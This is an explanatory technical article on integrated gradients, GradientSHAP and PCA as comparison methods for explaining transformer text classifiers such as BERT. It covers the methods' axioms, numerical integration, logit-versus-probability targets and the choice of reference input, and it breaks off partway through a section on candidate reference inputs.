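# Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and PCA as Baselines for Explaining Text Classifiers: Assumptions and Known Weaknesses

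## What does it mean to explain a text classifier, and why are these three methods used as yardsticks?

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process all the words of a text together. Each prediction results from millions of multiplications, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why the model classified a particular review as positive. Explanation methods are meant to identify the reasons. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with older ones to show that it is an improvement, and integrated gradients (IG), GradientSHAP and principal component analysis (PCA) are common baselines. IG and GradientSHAP score how much each word contributed to the output. PCA finds the directions in which the model's internal vectors vary most.

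### One review, from words to a probability

BERT-base, a transformer with about 110 million weights, still appears in many classification experiments. To classify the review "Dull plot, but wonderful acting." with BERT-base, the program first splits the text into seven tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. BERT also puts a special classification token in front of the text, which Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, describes as the place where information from the other tokens gathers. Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the token at the model's input.

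Twelve layers follow, and each begins with attention. For token *i*, the layer compares a query vector $q_i$, computed from that token, with a key vector $k_j$ from every token *j*, and turns the results into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, is a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values $v_j$. If the weights for "acting" are 0.6 on "wonderful", 0.3 on "acting" itself and 0.1 on everything else, the output for "acting" comes mostly from the value vector of "wonderful". BERT-base computes twelve such averages in parallel in every layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) points out that the layer also adds the old vector back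 in, rescales the result and passes it through a small feed-forward network, and that the attention weights include no information about these steps. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer.

After the last layer, a classification head takes the hidden state of the classification token and computes a logit, a raw score with no fixed range, for each class. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With a logit of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is $e^2/(e^2+e^{-1})$, or about 0.95. An explanation can target either the logit or the probability. A token that only lowers the negative logit raises the probability of "positive" without changing the positive logit. For this reason, *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for explaining transformers, uses the logit by default.

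A gradient is a list of slopes, one for every number in every embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would change if that number alone moved slightly. A slope of 0.4 means that raising the number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.004. The seven tokens of the review have 7 × 768 = 5,376 such numbers, and a single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. The slopes hold only for tiny changes, and deleting "wonderful" is a larger one, so IG and GradientSHAP both collect gradients at several points between an uninformative input and the real one.

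### Attribution and the analysis of representations

Attribution gives each part of an input a number for its share of the model's output for that input. In the example, a method might return +2.4 for "wonderful", −1.1 for "dull" and values near zero for the rest. IG and GradientSHAP both produce such lists.

Unlike the other two methods, PCA is a form of representation analysis, which looks for structure in the hidden states of many texts. For example, a researcher might run 10,000 reviews through the classifier and save one hidden state for each. PCA then finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It doesn't score tokens. It also doesn't use the logits, so a direction can have a large variance and no effect on the prediction.

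A single study can use both families for separate jobs. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses PCA to draw a two-dimensional map of hidden states from Llama 3.1 Instruct on two sets of tweets, and IG to find the words that activate a learned concept. One news story activated two sport concepts but also a concept for world events. The attributions traced the world events concept to the pattern "(AFP) AFP", a news agency's tag, which a PCA map of whole texts could not have picked out.

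Researchers have to add steps to PCA before it can help explain predictions. Poché and colleagues' library uses a four-step procedure. It splits the model at some layer and collects hidden states, learns a set of directions from them (with PCA or another method), labels each direction, and uses gradients to estimate how much each direction matters for the output. PCA can only do the second step. If the final explanation is useless, the fault may lie with the model, the directions or the labels, and the library's developers concede that they lack ways to determine which.

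Biccari and colleagues compared the two families on transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. They used PCA, expected gradients (the quantity that GradientSHAP estimates) and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. The rollout ranking matched the others on some of the top variables but only weakly over the full list. They ran PCA on the input data, not on hidden states, so the numbers do not carry over to text, but their interpretation does. They expect such disagreement between methods that measure different things, and that seems right, because a variable can vary a great deal without the model using it.

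The word "baseline" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Mihaila uses it for thirteen methods that compete with a new one, and also, when describing IG, for the input where IG's path starts. That input stands for "no information", such as a text of blank tokens. From here on, *reference input* means this starting input, and *comparison method* means a competing method. A badly chosen reference input makes IG a poor comparison method.

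### Faithful, plausible, or both

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a classifier has learned to label any review containing the word "acting" as positive. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights "acting" is faithful but implausible. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) notes that plausible highlights may help people who annotate texts, whereas anyone debugging a model needs faithful ones.

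Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the scores with the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested for this agreement in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, but warned that it does not necessarily mean the scores explain the prediction. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) rated IG high on faithfulness after inspecting plots in which words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" received high scores. Those plots are evidence of plausibility, but they cannot rule out that the classifier relied on something else.

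Two common tests of faithfulness remove tokens from the text and measure how much the model's output drops. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top-scored tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. If removing "wonderful" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.65. If "wonderful" alone still gives 0.93, sufficiency is 0.02. As *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on those tokens, and low sufficiency, because they were nearly enough to produce it.

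Both numbers depend on how many tokens count as "top". Atanasova and colleagues avoided a fixed cut-off by masking 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens and computing the area under the resulting curve. Both numbers also depend on what replaces a missing token, since a review with many tokens removed is unlike anything in the training data. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) considered complete removal inaccurate, so *EvalxNLP*, their toolkit for benchmarking attribution methods, uses softer versions of the measures that perturb tokens at random according to their scores. On film reviews, DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, ranked first overall on faithfulness, SHAP on plausibility, and IG on conciseness.

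AUROC can be used when someone knows, or has decided, which tokens are important. It is the chance that a method scores a random important token above a random unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If "wonderful" and "dull" are the important tokens among the review's seven, there are 2 × 5 = 10 pairs to compare. A method that puts "wonderful" first but ranks "dull" below "plot" and "but" orders eight of them correctly and has an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC measures plausibility when annotators marked the important words, but it comes much closer to measuring faithfulness when an experimenter planted them and the model demonstrably uses them.

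### Why researchers compare against these three

Computing time is one reason these methods are used as yardsticks. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that IG took 6.45 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B. That is about ten times as long as multiplying a single gradient by the input (0.63 seconds), but two methods that repeatedly replace tokens and rerun the model took 17.5 and 45.2 seconds. Expected gradients can require less compute than IG, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a version that needs only one backward pass per example. PCA needs no gradients, just one forward pass per text and a standard matrix routine.

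The methods are also easy to obtain. Interpreto offers all three. Dhaini and colleagues used the IG implementation in Captum, a widely used PyTorch library. So did *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026), which tested a new attribution method on five text datasets. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tests IG, GradientSHAP and a variant of IG that follows a curved path, all at the word level. For internal vectors, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of satellite data, calls PCA "the natural first look at any embedding".

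Integrated Gradients (IG), GradientSHAP and PCA don't need examples of correct explanations. Mihaila's method does, because it is a small network that learns from marked words in thousands of texts. On the SST-2 film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.398 for agreement with human annotators, against 0.350 for the best comparison method. The result is more impressive because the training data came from tasks other than the one tested. However, the test measures what the network was trained to imitate, while IG was not trained on marked words at all. The higher score is evidence that the network's explanations are more plausible to people, but it doesn't show whether they are more faithful to the classifier.

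### What a weak comparison method does to a claim

A claim that a method is better than IG is informative only if IG did well in that experiment. On SST-2, masking the top tokens chosen by the best variant of Azarkhalili and colleagues' method lowered the predicted probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.401 for IG. Across the five datasets, the lead over IG ranged from 0.009 to 0.030. With gaps this small, a better reference input for IG could plausibly change the order. Because they compared their method with thirteen others, their results also show that an older technique beat both IG and the new method on the Yelp reviews.

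Comparing against a single method would have hidden that, and in another case it would have badly misled readers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) takes a variant of IG designed for images and tests it on text. Plain IG was ahead in three of four settings. In the fourth, BERT-large on IMDb reviews, the variant scored up to 0.175 and IG scored 0.162, but the simplest method in the test, the gradient multiplied by the input, beat both with 0.195.

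Random attributions are also a useful baseline because they contain no information about the model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* includes them in its comparison. On IMDb, they scored 0.707 on a normalised form of sufficiency, where higher is better. IG scored 0.745, but three other gradient-based methods scored below random, so a new method could beat several established ones on this measure without using any information about the model. On the matching form of comprehensiveness, IG scored only slightly higher than random attributions, at 0.185 against 0.182.

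For PCA, the corresponding minimum standard is giving no explanation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, predict a text classifier's answers with and without explanations of that classifier. Across 24,560 settings, which varied the dataset, classifier and prompt, PCA ranked sixth of seven, one place below no explanation. The order of those two varied, and PCA came out just ahead for Llama-3-8B. Because giving no explanation often beats PCA in such a test, a method that beats PCA may still be no better than no explanation. GPT-4o-mini stood in for human readers, who might rank the methods differently.

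A baseline sometimes performs poorly because of its settings. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares PCA with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each hidden state from a small number of learned directions. Each method could use 64 coefficients besides the first principal component. When PCA was restricted to the same 64 components for every token of GPT-2, it left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 14% for a standard autoencoder. When PCA used the best 64 for each token, a choice the autoencoder also makes token by token, it left 36% unexplained. The autoencoder still did better on all nine models tested, but on GPT-2 almost half of the original gap came from the restriction on PCA. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that several simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts.

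## How do integrated gradients work, and what do their axioms guarantee?

A plain gradient can be zero for an input that clearly changed the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, illustrate this with a tiny network. It has one input and one ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

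$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a function of $x$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. Between a reference input of 0 and a real input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and only $x$ can have caused that. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input. Researchers call this saturation. It also affects text classifiers. Once "wonderful" has raised the probability of "positive" close to 1, small changes to the word's embedding hardly change that probability.

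### Adding up slopes along a line

IG avoids the problem by measuring the slope at every point between the reference input $x'$ and the real input $x$. For a model output $F$, the score of input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is how far number $i$ moves. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which equals the change in the output.

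The scores always add up in this way. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The fundamental theorem of calculus turns the left side into $g(1) - g(0)$, and each term on the right becomes an IG score:

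$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference, so the scores are in the same units as the output. If the probability of "positive" is 0.50 for the reference and 0.95 for the review, the scores sum to 0.45, and a token with a score of 0.20 accounts for 0.20 of that 0.45 increase.

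For the function $F = x_1 x_2^2$, with (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the input, IG gives the second variable twice as much credit as the first because it enters the product twice. Both variables equal $\alpha$ along the line from reference to input, so the slopes with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $x_2^2 = \alpha^2$ and $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$. Their integrals are 1/3 and 2/3, which sum to 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that IG divides any such product in proportion to the exponents.

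The original proof of completeness by Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that $F$ is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere, which is too weak. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They repaired the proof by limiting how steep the function can be and by requiring slopes at almost every point of the integration path. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ breaks the second condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where its slopes don't exist at any point. This hardly matters for BERT, because its activation function is smooth. The practical difficulty with BERT is computing the integral accurately.

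### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from unnatural test inputs. They therefore listed properties that any good method should have, called them axioms, and looked for a method that had them all. In their wording a "feature" is a single input number:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
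- Sensitivity (b), which economists call "dummy": if the function does not depend mathematically on a feature, that feature's score is always zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs get identical scores, whatever their internal design.
- Linearity: the scores for $a f_1 + b f_2$ are $a$ times the scores for $f_1$ plus $b$ times the scores for $f_2$.
- Completeness: the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.
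- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal scores.

IG satisfies all six. Plain gradients fail sensitivity (a), as the ReLU example shows. DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance, because it passes differences in activation back through the layers and the result depends on what the layers are. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

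$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 on both networks, while DeepLIFT's scores differ between them. This is a defect, but a method that has it can still perform well in practice, as DeepLIFT did in the benchmark of Dhaini and colleagues.

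For BERT-base, a feature is one of the 768 numbers in a token's embedding, not the token itself. Sensitivity (a) applies only when the input and the reference differ in a single feature, which never happens in text because replacing a token changes all 768 numbers at once. Completeness does cover this replacement. If the input and the reference differ in only one token, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every other token, so the attributions for the changed token's numbers must sum to the whole difference in the model's output.

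### How special is the straight line?

A curve from the reference to the input would also give scores. For any path $\gamma$ that starts at $x'$ and ends at $x$, the path method is

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

IG is the path method that uses the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example $x_1 x_2^2$, this path gives $x_1$ a score of 1/3 and $x_2$ a score of 2/3. Raising $x_1$ to 1 first and then $x_2$ gives scores of 0 and 1, because the product stays at zero until $x_2$ moves. The opposite order gives 1 and 0. The scores sum to 1 on all three paths, so completeness alone doesn't determine which path to use.

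Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons to prefer IG. First, they claimed that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They based this claim on an economics paper, *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004). In cost sharing, several participants place demands on a joint project, $F$ is the total cost, and the scores are the participants' shares of that cost. Second, they claimed that, among path methods, only IG's straight-line path preserves symmetry.

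Their proof of the symmetry claim starts from a path that leaves the diagonal, so one variable is larger than the other for a stretch. On that stretch $F$ behaves like the product of the two variables, and elsewhere it is constant. The slope for each variable is then the current value of the other, so the smaller variable has steeper slopes and receives more credit, even though the two play identical roles. The simplest case is $F = x_1 x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives $x_1$ a score of 1/3 and $x_2$ a score of 2/3, while the straight line gives each 1/2.

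Both claims are false as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks. In cost sharing, a larger demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A classifier's output can fall as an input increases, so negative attributions must be allowed, and this also allows methods that the theorem was supposed to exclude.

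For the earlier function $x_1 x_2^2$, a path with a detour, (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, ½), (1, ½), (1, 1), gives scores of −0.75 for $x_1$ and 1.75 for $x_2$. The scores sum to 1, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But the negative score makes no sense, because raising $x_1$ can never lower this function. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction, and averages of scores over such paths, none of which can produce the −0.75.

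Lundstrom and colleagues restored the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if no feature lowers the output on its way from the reference to the input. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages over monotone paths. They left open whether, without the extra axiom, every method that satisfies the original four is an average over paths, including non-monotone ones. As a smaller correction, they noted that completeness implies sensitivity (a) only for monotone paths. On a non-monotone path, a feature with the same value at both ends can change along the way and receive a nonzero score.

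The symmetry claim fails for a different reason. The axiom applies only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, and it satisfies the axiom as written. They call it artificial and see no reason to use it. But the axiom almost never applies to text, because two embedding numbers almost never have exactly the same value, and swapping them would change the output of any real classifier.

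Other axioms can restore uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Affine scale invariance lets one rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. All features then have the same start and end values, so symmetry applies to every pair and the path must be straight. It stays straight when the rescaling is undone. They also found sets of axioms that single out IG among all attribution methods. One set includes proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. They admit that proportionality looks more sensible for dividing money than for explaining a model.

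None of this makes IG the only correct method. The Shapley value, which GradientSHAP aims to approximate, also satisfies the axioms, because it averages over all orders in which the features can switch one at a time from reference to input, and each order is a monotone path. On $x_1 x_2^2$ it gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues knew of this exception and compared the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number along the whole line, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists, because economists have proved that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

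### From embedding numbers to a token score

IG on BERT-base returns 768 scores per token, and readers want one. The simplest way to combine them is to add them up, which is the same as taking the dot product of the average gradient with $x - x'$ for that token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* uses this form. Others take a norm, which measures the size of the list of scores and ignores their signs. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), a study with BERT, takes the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The table shows the difference for three tokens with invented scores and only three numbers per embedding:

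| Token | Scores of the three numbers | Signed sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | +0.2, +0.3, +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.41 |
| acting | +0.9, −0.8, +0.1 | +0.2 | 1.21 |
| dull | −0.4, −0.3, +0.1 | −0.6 | 0.51 |

The signed sum makes "wonderful" the strongest evidence for the positive label and counts "dull" against it. The norm ranks "acting" first, "dull" second and "wonderful" last, and doesn't show that "dull" counts against the label. The two versions can therefore give completely different explanations of the same review, although papers may report either one as "IG". *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the L2 norm with the mean for methods that score each number in an embedding. For IG, the mean is the signed sum divided by 768, so it keeps the sign and the ranking, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

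The norm also violates completeness, and it violates linearity because a model and its negative get the same scores. It depends on the coordinates used for the embeddings, too. For example, if a token's embedding has moved by (1, 1) from the reference and the average gradient is (1, −1), the products are 1 and −1, with a sum of 0 and a norm of 1.41. If all the embeddings are rotated by 45 degrees and the first layer rotates them back, the classifier's output is the same for every text, but the movement becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −1.41). Both products are then 0, so the norm falls to 0, while the signed sum is still 0.

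There is some evidence for using norms, but it comes from plain gradients. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tested methods on BERT classifiers whose training data contained planted tokens that determined the label. The L2 norm of the gradient found between 87% and 100% of the planted tokens, depending on the dataset and the type of pattern, while the mean found between 34% and 46%. But a raw gradient hasn't been multiplied by the change in each embedding value from baseline to input, so its mean has no clear interpretation, unlike the signed sum of IG scores. The result is a good reason to include gradient norms in a comparison, but it doesn't show that IG scores should be combined with a norm. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tests both signed and absolute variants of IG, which seems safer for a benchmark.

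When a word spans several tokens, a word-level score requires combining their scores. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* adds the scores of the three tokens its model produced for "unmotivated", which preserves completeness. For display, the paper also sets to zero any score whose sign disagrees with the overall prediction. Readers may find that clearer, but it hides the evidence against the prediction, and the remaining scores no longer sum to the change in output.

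### Logit or probability

The scores also depend on which output $F$ stands for. Sundararajan and colleagues defined $F$ as a number between 0 and 1, which fits a probability, while many tools use the logit. For two classes with logits $z_+$ and $z_-$ and probability $p$ for "positive", the gradients are related by

$$\nabla p = p(1 - p)\,(\nabla z_+ - \nabla z_-)$$

The probability thus depends only on the difference between the logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for image heatmaps. With any number of classes, the heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the heatmaps for the logits.

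Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue against using logits because adding the same input-dependent term to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the probabilities. For example, adding a large term that depends only on the comma to both logits of a review classifier would leave every prediction unchanged but make the comma the top-scored token for the "positive" logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes this kind of change to an image network, using a term that depends on one corner of a late layer. The change badly distorted the logit heatmaps but left the probability heatmaps and the predictions the same. This change was deliberate, but Lerma and Lucas warn that two ordinary training runs could also produce similar probabilities and different logits.

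The argument for using logits is that probabilities saturate. At $p = 0.95$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475, so the probability has almost no slope. Lerma and Lucas consider this a minor problem for IG, which also collects gradients earlier on the line, and they recommend probabilities. The planted-token experiments in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* suggest otherwise. IG was the only gradient-based method there for which the choice made much difference. With mask tokens as the reference and a single planted token, IG on BERT ranked that token first in 71% of SST-2 texts with logits and 48% with probabilities. The figures were 99% and 80% on IMDb, and 69% and 27% on toxic comments. With an all-zero reference, the choice made no difference.

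These results do not refute the case against logits. The classifiers in that experiment used a sigmoid function to convert a single logit into a probability, so any change in the logit also changed the probability. The experiment could therefore show only the harm caused by saturation.

For a two-class softmax model, the difference $z_+ - z_-$ avoids both problems. Anything added to both logits cancels, and the difference does not flatten as the probability approaches 1. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes this contrastive form for simpler gradient methods in language models. It needs almost no extra computation with IG because, by linearity, the score for the difference is the difference between the two logits' scores. Lerma and Lucas also suggest using the log probability, but in their preliminary tests on images it rarely gave noticeably different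 results from the probability itself.

### How many steps are enough?

A computer cannot evaluate the gradient at every point of a line, so it takes $m$ evenly spaced steps and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is a right-hand sum, because it uses the slope at the far end of each step. For $x_1 x_2^2$ the slopes grow along the line, so the sum is too high. With 10 steps the scores are 0.385 and 0.770, which total 1.155 instead of the true 1. With 100 steps the total is 1.015. Using the slope at the middle of each step gives a total of 0.9975 with 10 steps. Singhi and Swain (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, optimise the positions of the sample points and report that this can reduce the computation to as little as a quarter.

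Sundararajan and colleagues advised using 20 to 300 steps, which they found enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of $F(x) - F(x')$. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system they described as highly nonlinear. They also told developers to check the sum and use more steps if it is not close to this difference. Their text models were a convolutional network and a recurrent one, so they did not test these step counts on BERT.

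*The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) measured the approximation error of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on 100 texts from each of three datasets. This error is the gap between the actual and correct totals, as a share of the correct total. For BERT-large on news articles, the error fell below 5% within 100 steps for more than 60 of the 100 texts, and within 1,000 steps for 98. The worst of the twelve combinations of model and dataset was RoBERTa-base on SST-2, where 95 texts fell below 5% within 1,000 steps. This criterion was lenient, because a text counted once its error first fell below 5%, even if it later rose. A few texts still had errors above 700% at 5,000 steps.

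Makino and colleagues attribute the erratic errors to the gradient, which was close to zero along most of the line and very large in a few narrow places. A fixed grid of points can miss one of these places at one step count and hit it at another. For one text, the error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870. They therefore recommend choosing the number of steps for each text, for example by doubling it until the error settles. Using the same number for a whole dataset wastes computation on most texts and fails on some.

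The scores can rank features correctly even when their total is wrong. In the $x_1 x_2^2$ example with 10 steps, both scores are 15.5% too high, so their order and ratio are still right. On real classifiers, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* found that the approximation error kept falling until about 300 steps, but the curves for comprehensiveness and sufficiency were almost identical from 50 steps upwards. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* found little difference between 100 and 1,000 steps, except when IG used probabilities and had to find a planted token whose effect depended on a second one. In that case, with mask tokens as the reference, precision rose from 37% to 48% on SST-2 and from 34% to 47% on IMDb. Both studies averaged over many texts, which could hide a few with very bad scores.

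### What a correct total leaves open

The completeness check can fail to notice even large numerical errors, because they may cancel. Take

$$F = x_1 x_2^2 - x_3 x_4^2 + x_5$$

with every variable going from 0 to 1. The correct total is 1. A single step, which is simply the gradient multiplied by the input, gives scores of 1, 2, −1, −2 and 1. These also sum to 1, so the check passes perfectly, although the score for $x_2$ is three times its correct value of 2/3. Comparing the individual scores at two different step counts would expose the error.

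Even with perfect integration, the total does not determine how the credit should be divided. The detour that gave −0.75 and 1.75 passes the check, and so would a method that ignored the model's gradients and assigned the entire change in output to the full stop.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) addresses one part of this, namely that large positive and negative scores can offset each other. It proposes a stricter property, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute scores to sum to the absolute change in output. This is possible only if all non-zero scores have the same sign. For $F = x_1 - x_2$, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of +1 and −1, so no path method can satisfy the property. It also would not suit a review in which "wonderful" counts for the positive label and "dull" counts against it.

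The check also doesn't test the choice of reference input. Completeness holds for any reference input, so a text of blank tokens, a vector of zeros and an unrelated review can all produce correct totals but rank the words differently.

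## Which reference input can stand for missing text?

Changing the reference input can turn a word from evidence for a class into evidence against it. Suppose a toy classifier adds up a number for each word, with 3 for "wonderful" and 3.5 for "superb". IG gives "wonderful" a score of +3 if the reference replaces it with a blank worth 0, but −0.5 if the reference is the same review with "superb" in its place. Both scores are correct because they measure "wonderful" relative to different replacements.

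Sundararajan and colleagues justify the reference by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by imagining the same situation without it. For photographs, they use a black image. Text has no such obvious choice. Deleting a word shortens the text and moves every later word, but IG needs a reference with one vector for each vector in the input, so the word's vectors have to be replaced with others.

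### Why an unchanged token scores zero

A token with the same embedding in the input and the reference always scores zero, however much it matters, because IG multiplies the average gradient by the difference $x_i - x'_i$.

Suppose a classifier multiplies two numbers, one for each word of "not bad", and both numbers are −1. The output is 1, which counts as positive. If the reference is two blanks worth 0, each word scores 0.5. If the reference is "not" followed by a blank, only the second number changes, from 0 to −1. "Bad" then scores +1, so it accounts for the whole positive score. "Not" scores 0 because its number didn't change, even though it still determines the sign of the output.

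A score of zero can therefore mean that the model ignores a token, or only that the reference contains the same token. *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers* (Bartička, 2023) describes the same problem for images. If a network detects black circles on a white background and the reference is a black image, every pixel of the circle scores zero.

### Two ideas of "no information"

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined several references for image classifiers and concluded that each one contains an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. At least two such assumptions apply to text. The reference input should contain no words that carry meaning, and the model's output for it should show no preference for any class.

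Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal at all and whose output is close to zero. With a near-zero output, the scores add up to the output itself, so readers can ignore the reference. A near-zero output is not enough on its own, because someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero. Attributions measured from that photograph would partly reflect the altered microscope.

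Choosing a reference whose output is "close to zero" causes trouble when the output is a probability. If a two-class model gives the reference a 0.01 probability of "positive", it is almost certain of "negative". *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) instead describes the reference as an input that produces an uncertain prediction, so that the path leads from uncertainty to certainty. For two classes, that means a probability of 0.5. Applying IG to the difference between the two logits removes the conflict, because that difference is zero exactly when the probability is 0.5.

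### The candidates

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros at every word position for text, though they concede that this isn't a valid input, since no token has an all-zero embedding and training never includes one. With this baseline, the scores show how the output changes as each embedding grows from zero to its full length. The weakness is that words with short vectors change little along the way, so they tend to get small scores whatever they mean.

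The mean embedding is the average of all the vectors in the model's vocabulary. With this baseline, a token's score reflects how it differs from the average vocabulary entry, and anything all tokens have in common cancels out. However, the mean isn't a real token, and because it gives a rare symbol as much weight as "the", it may not lie near the embeddings of words in ordinary text.

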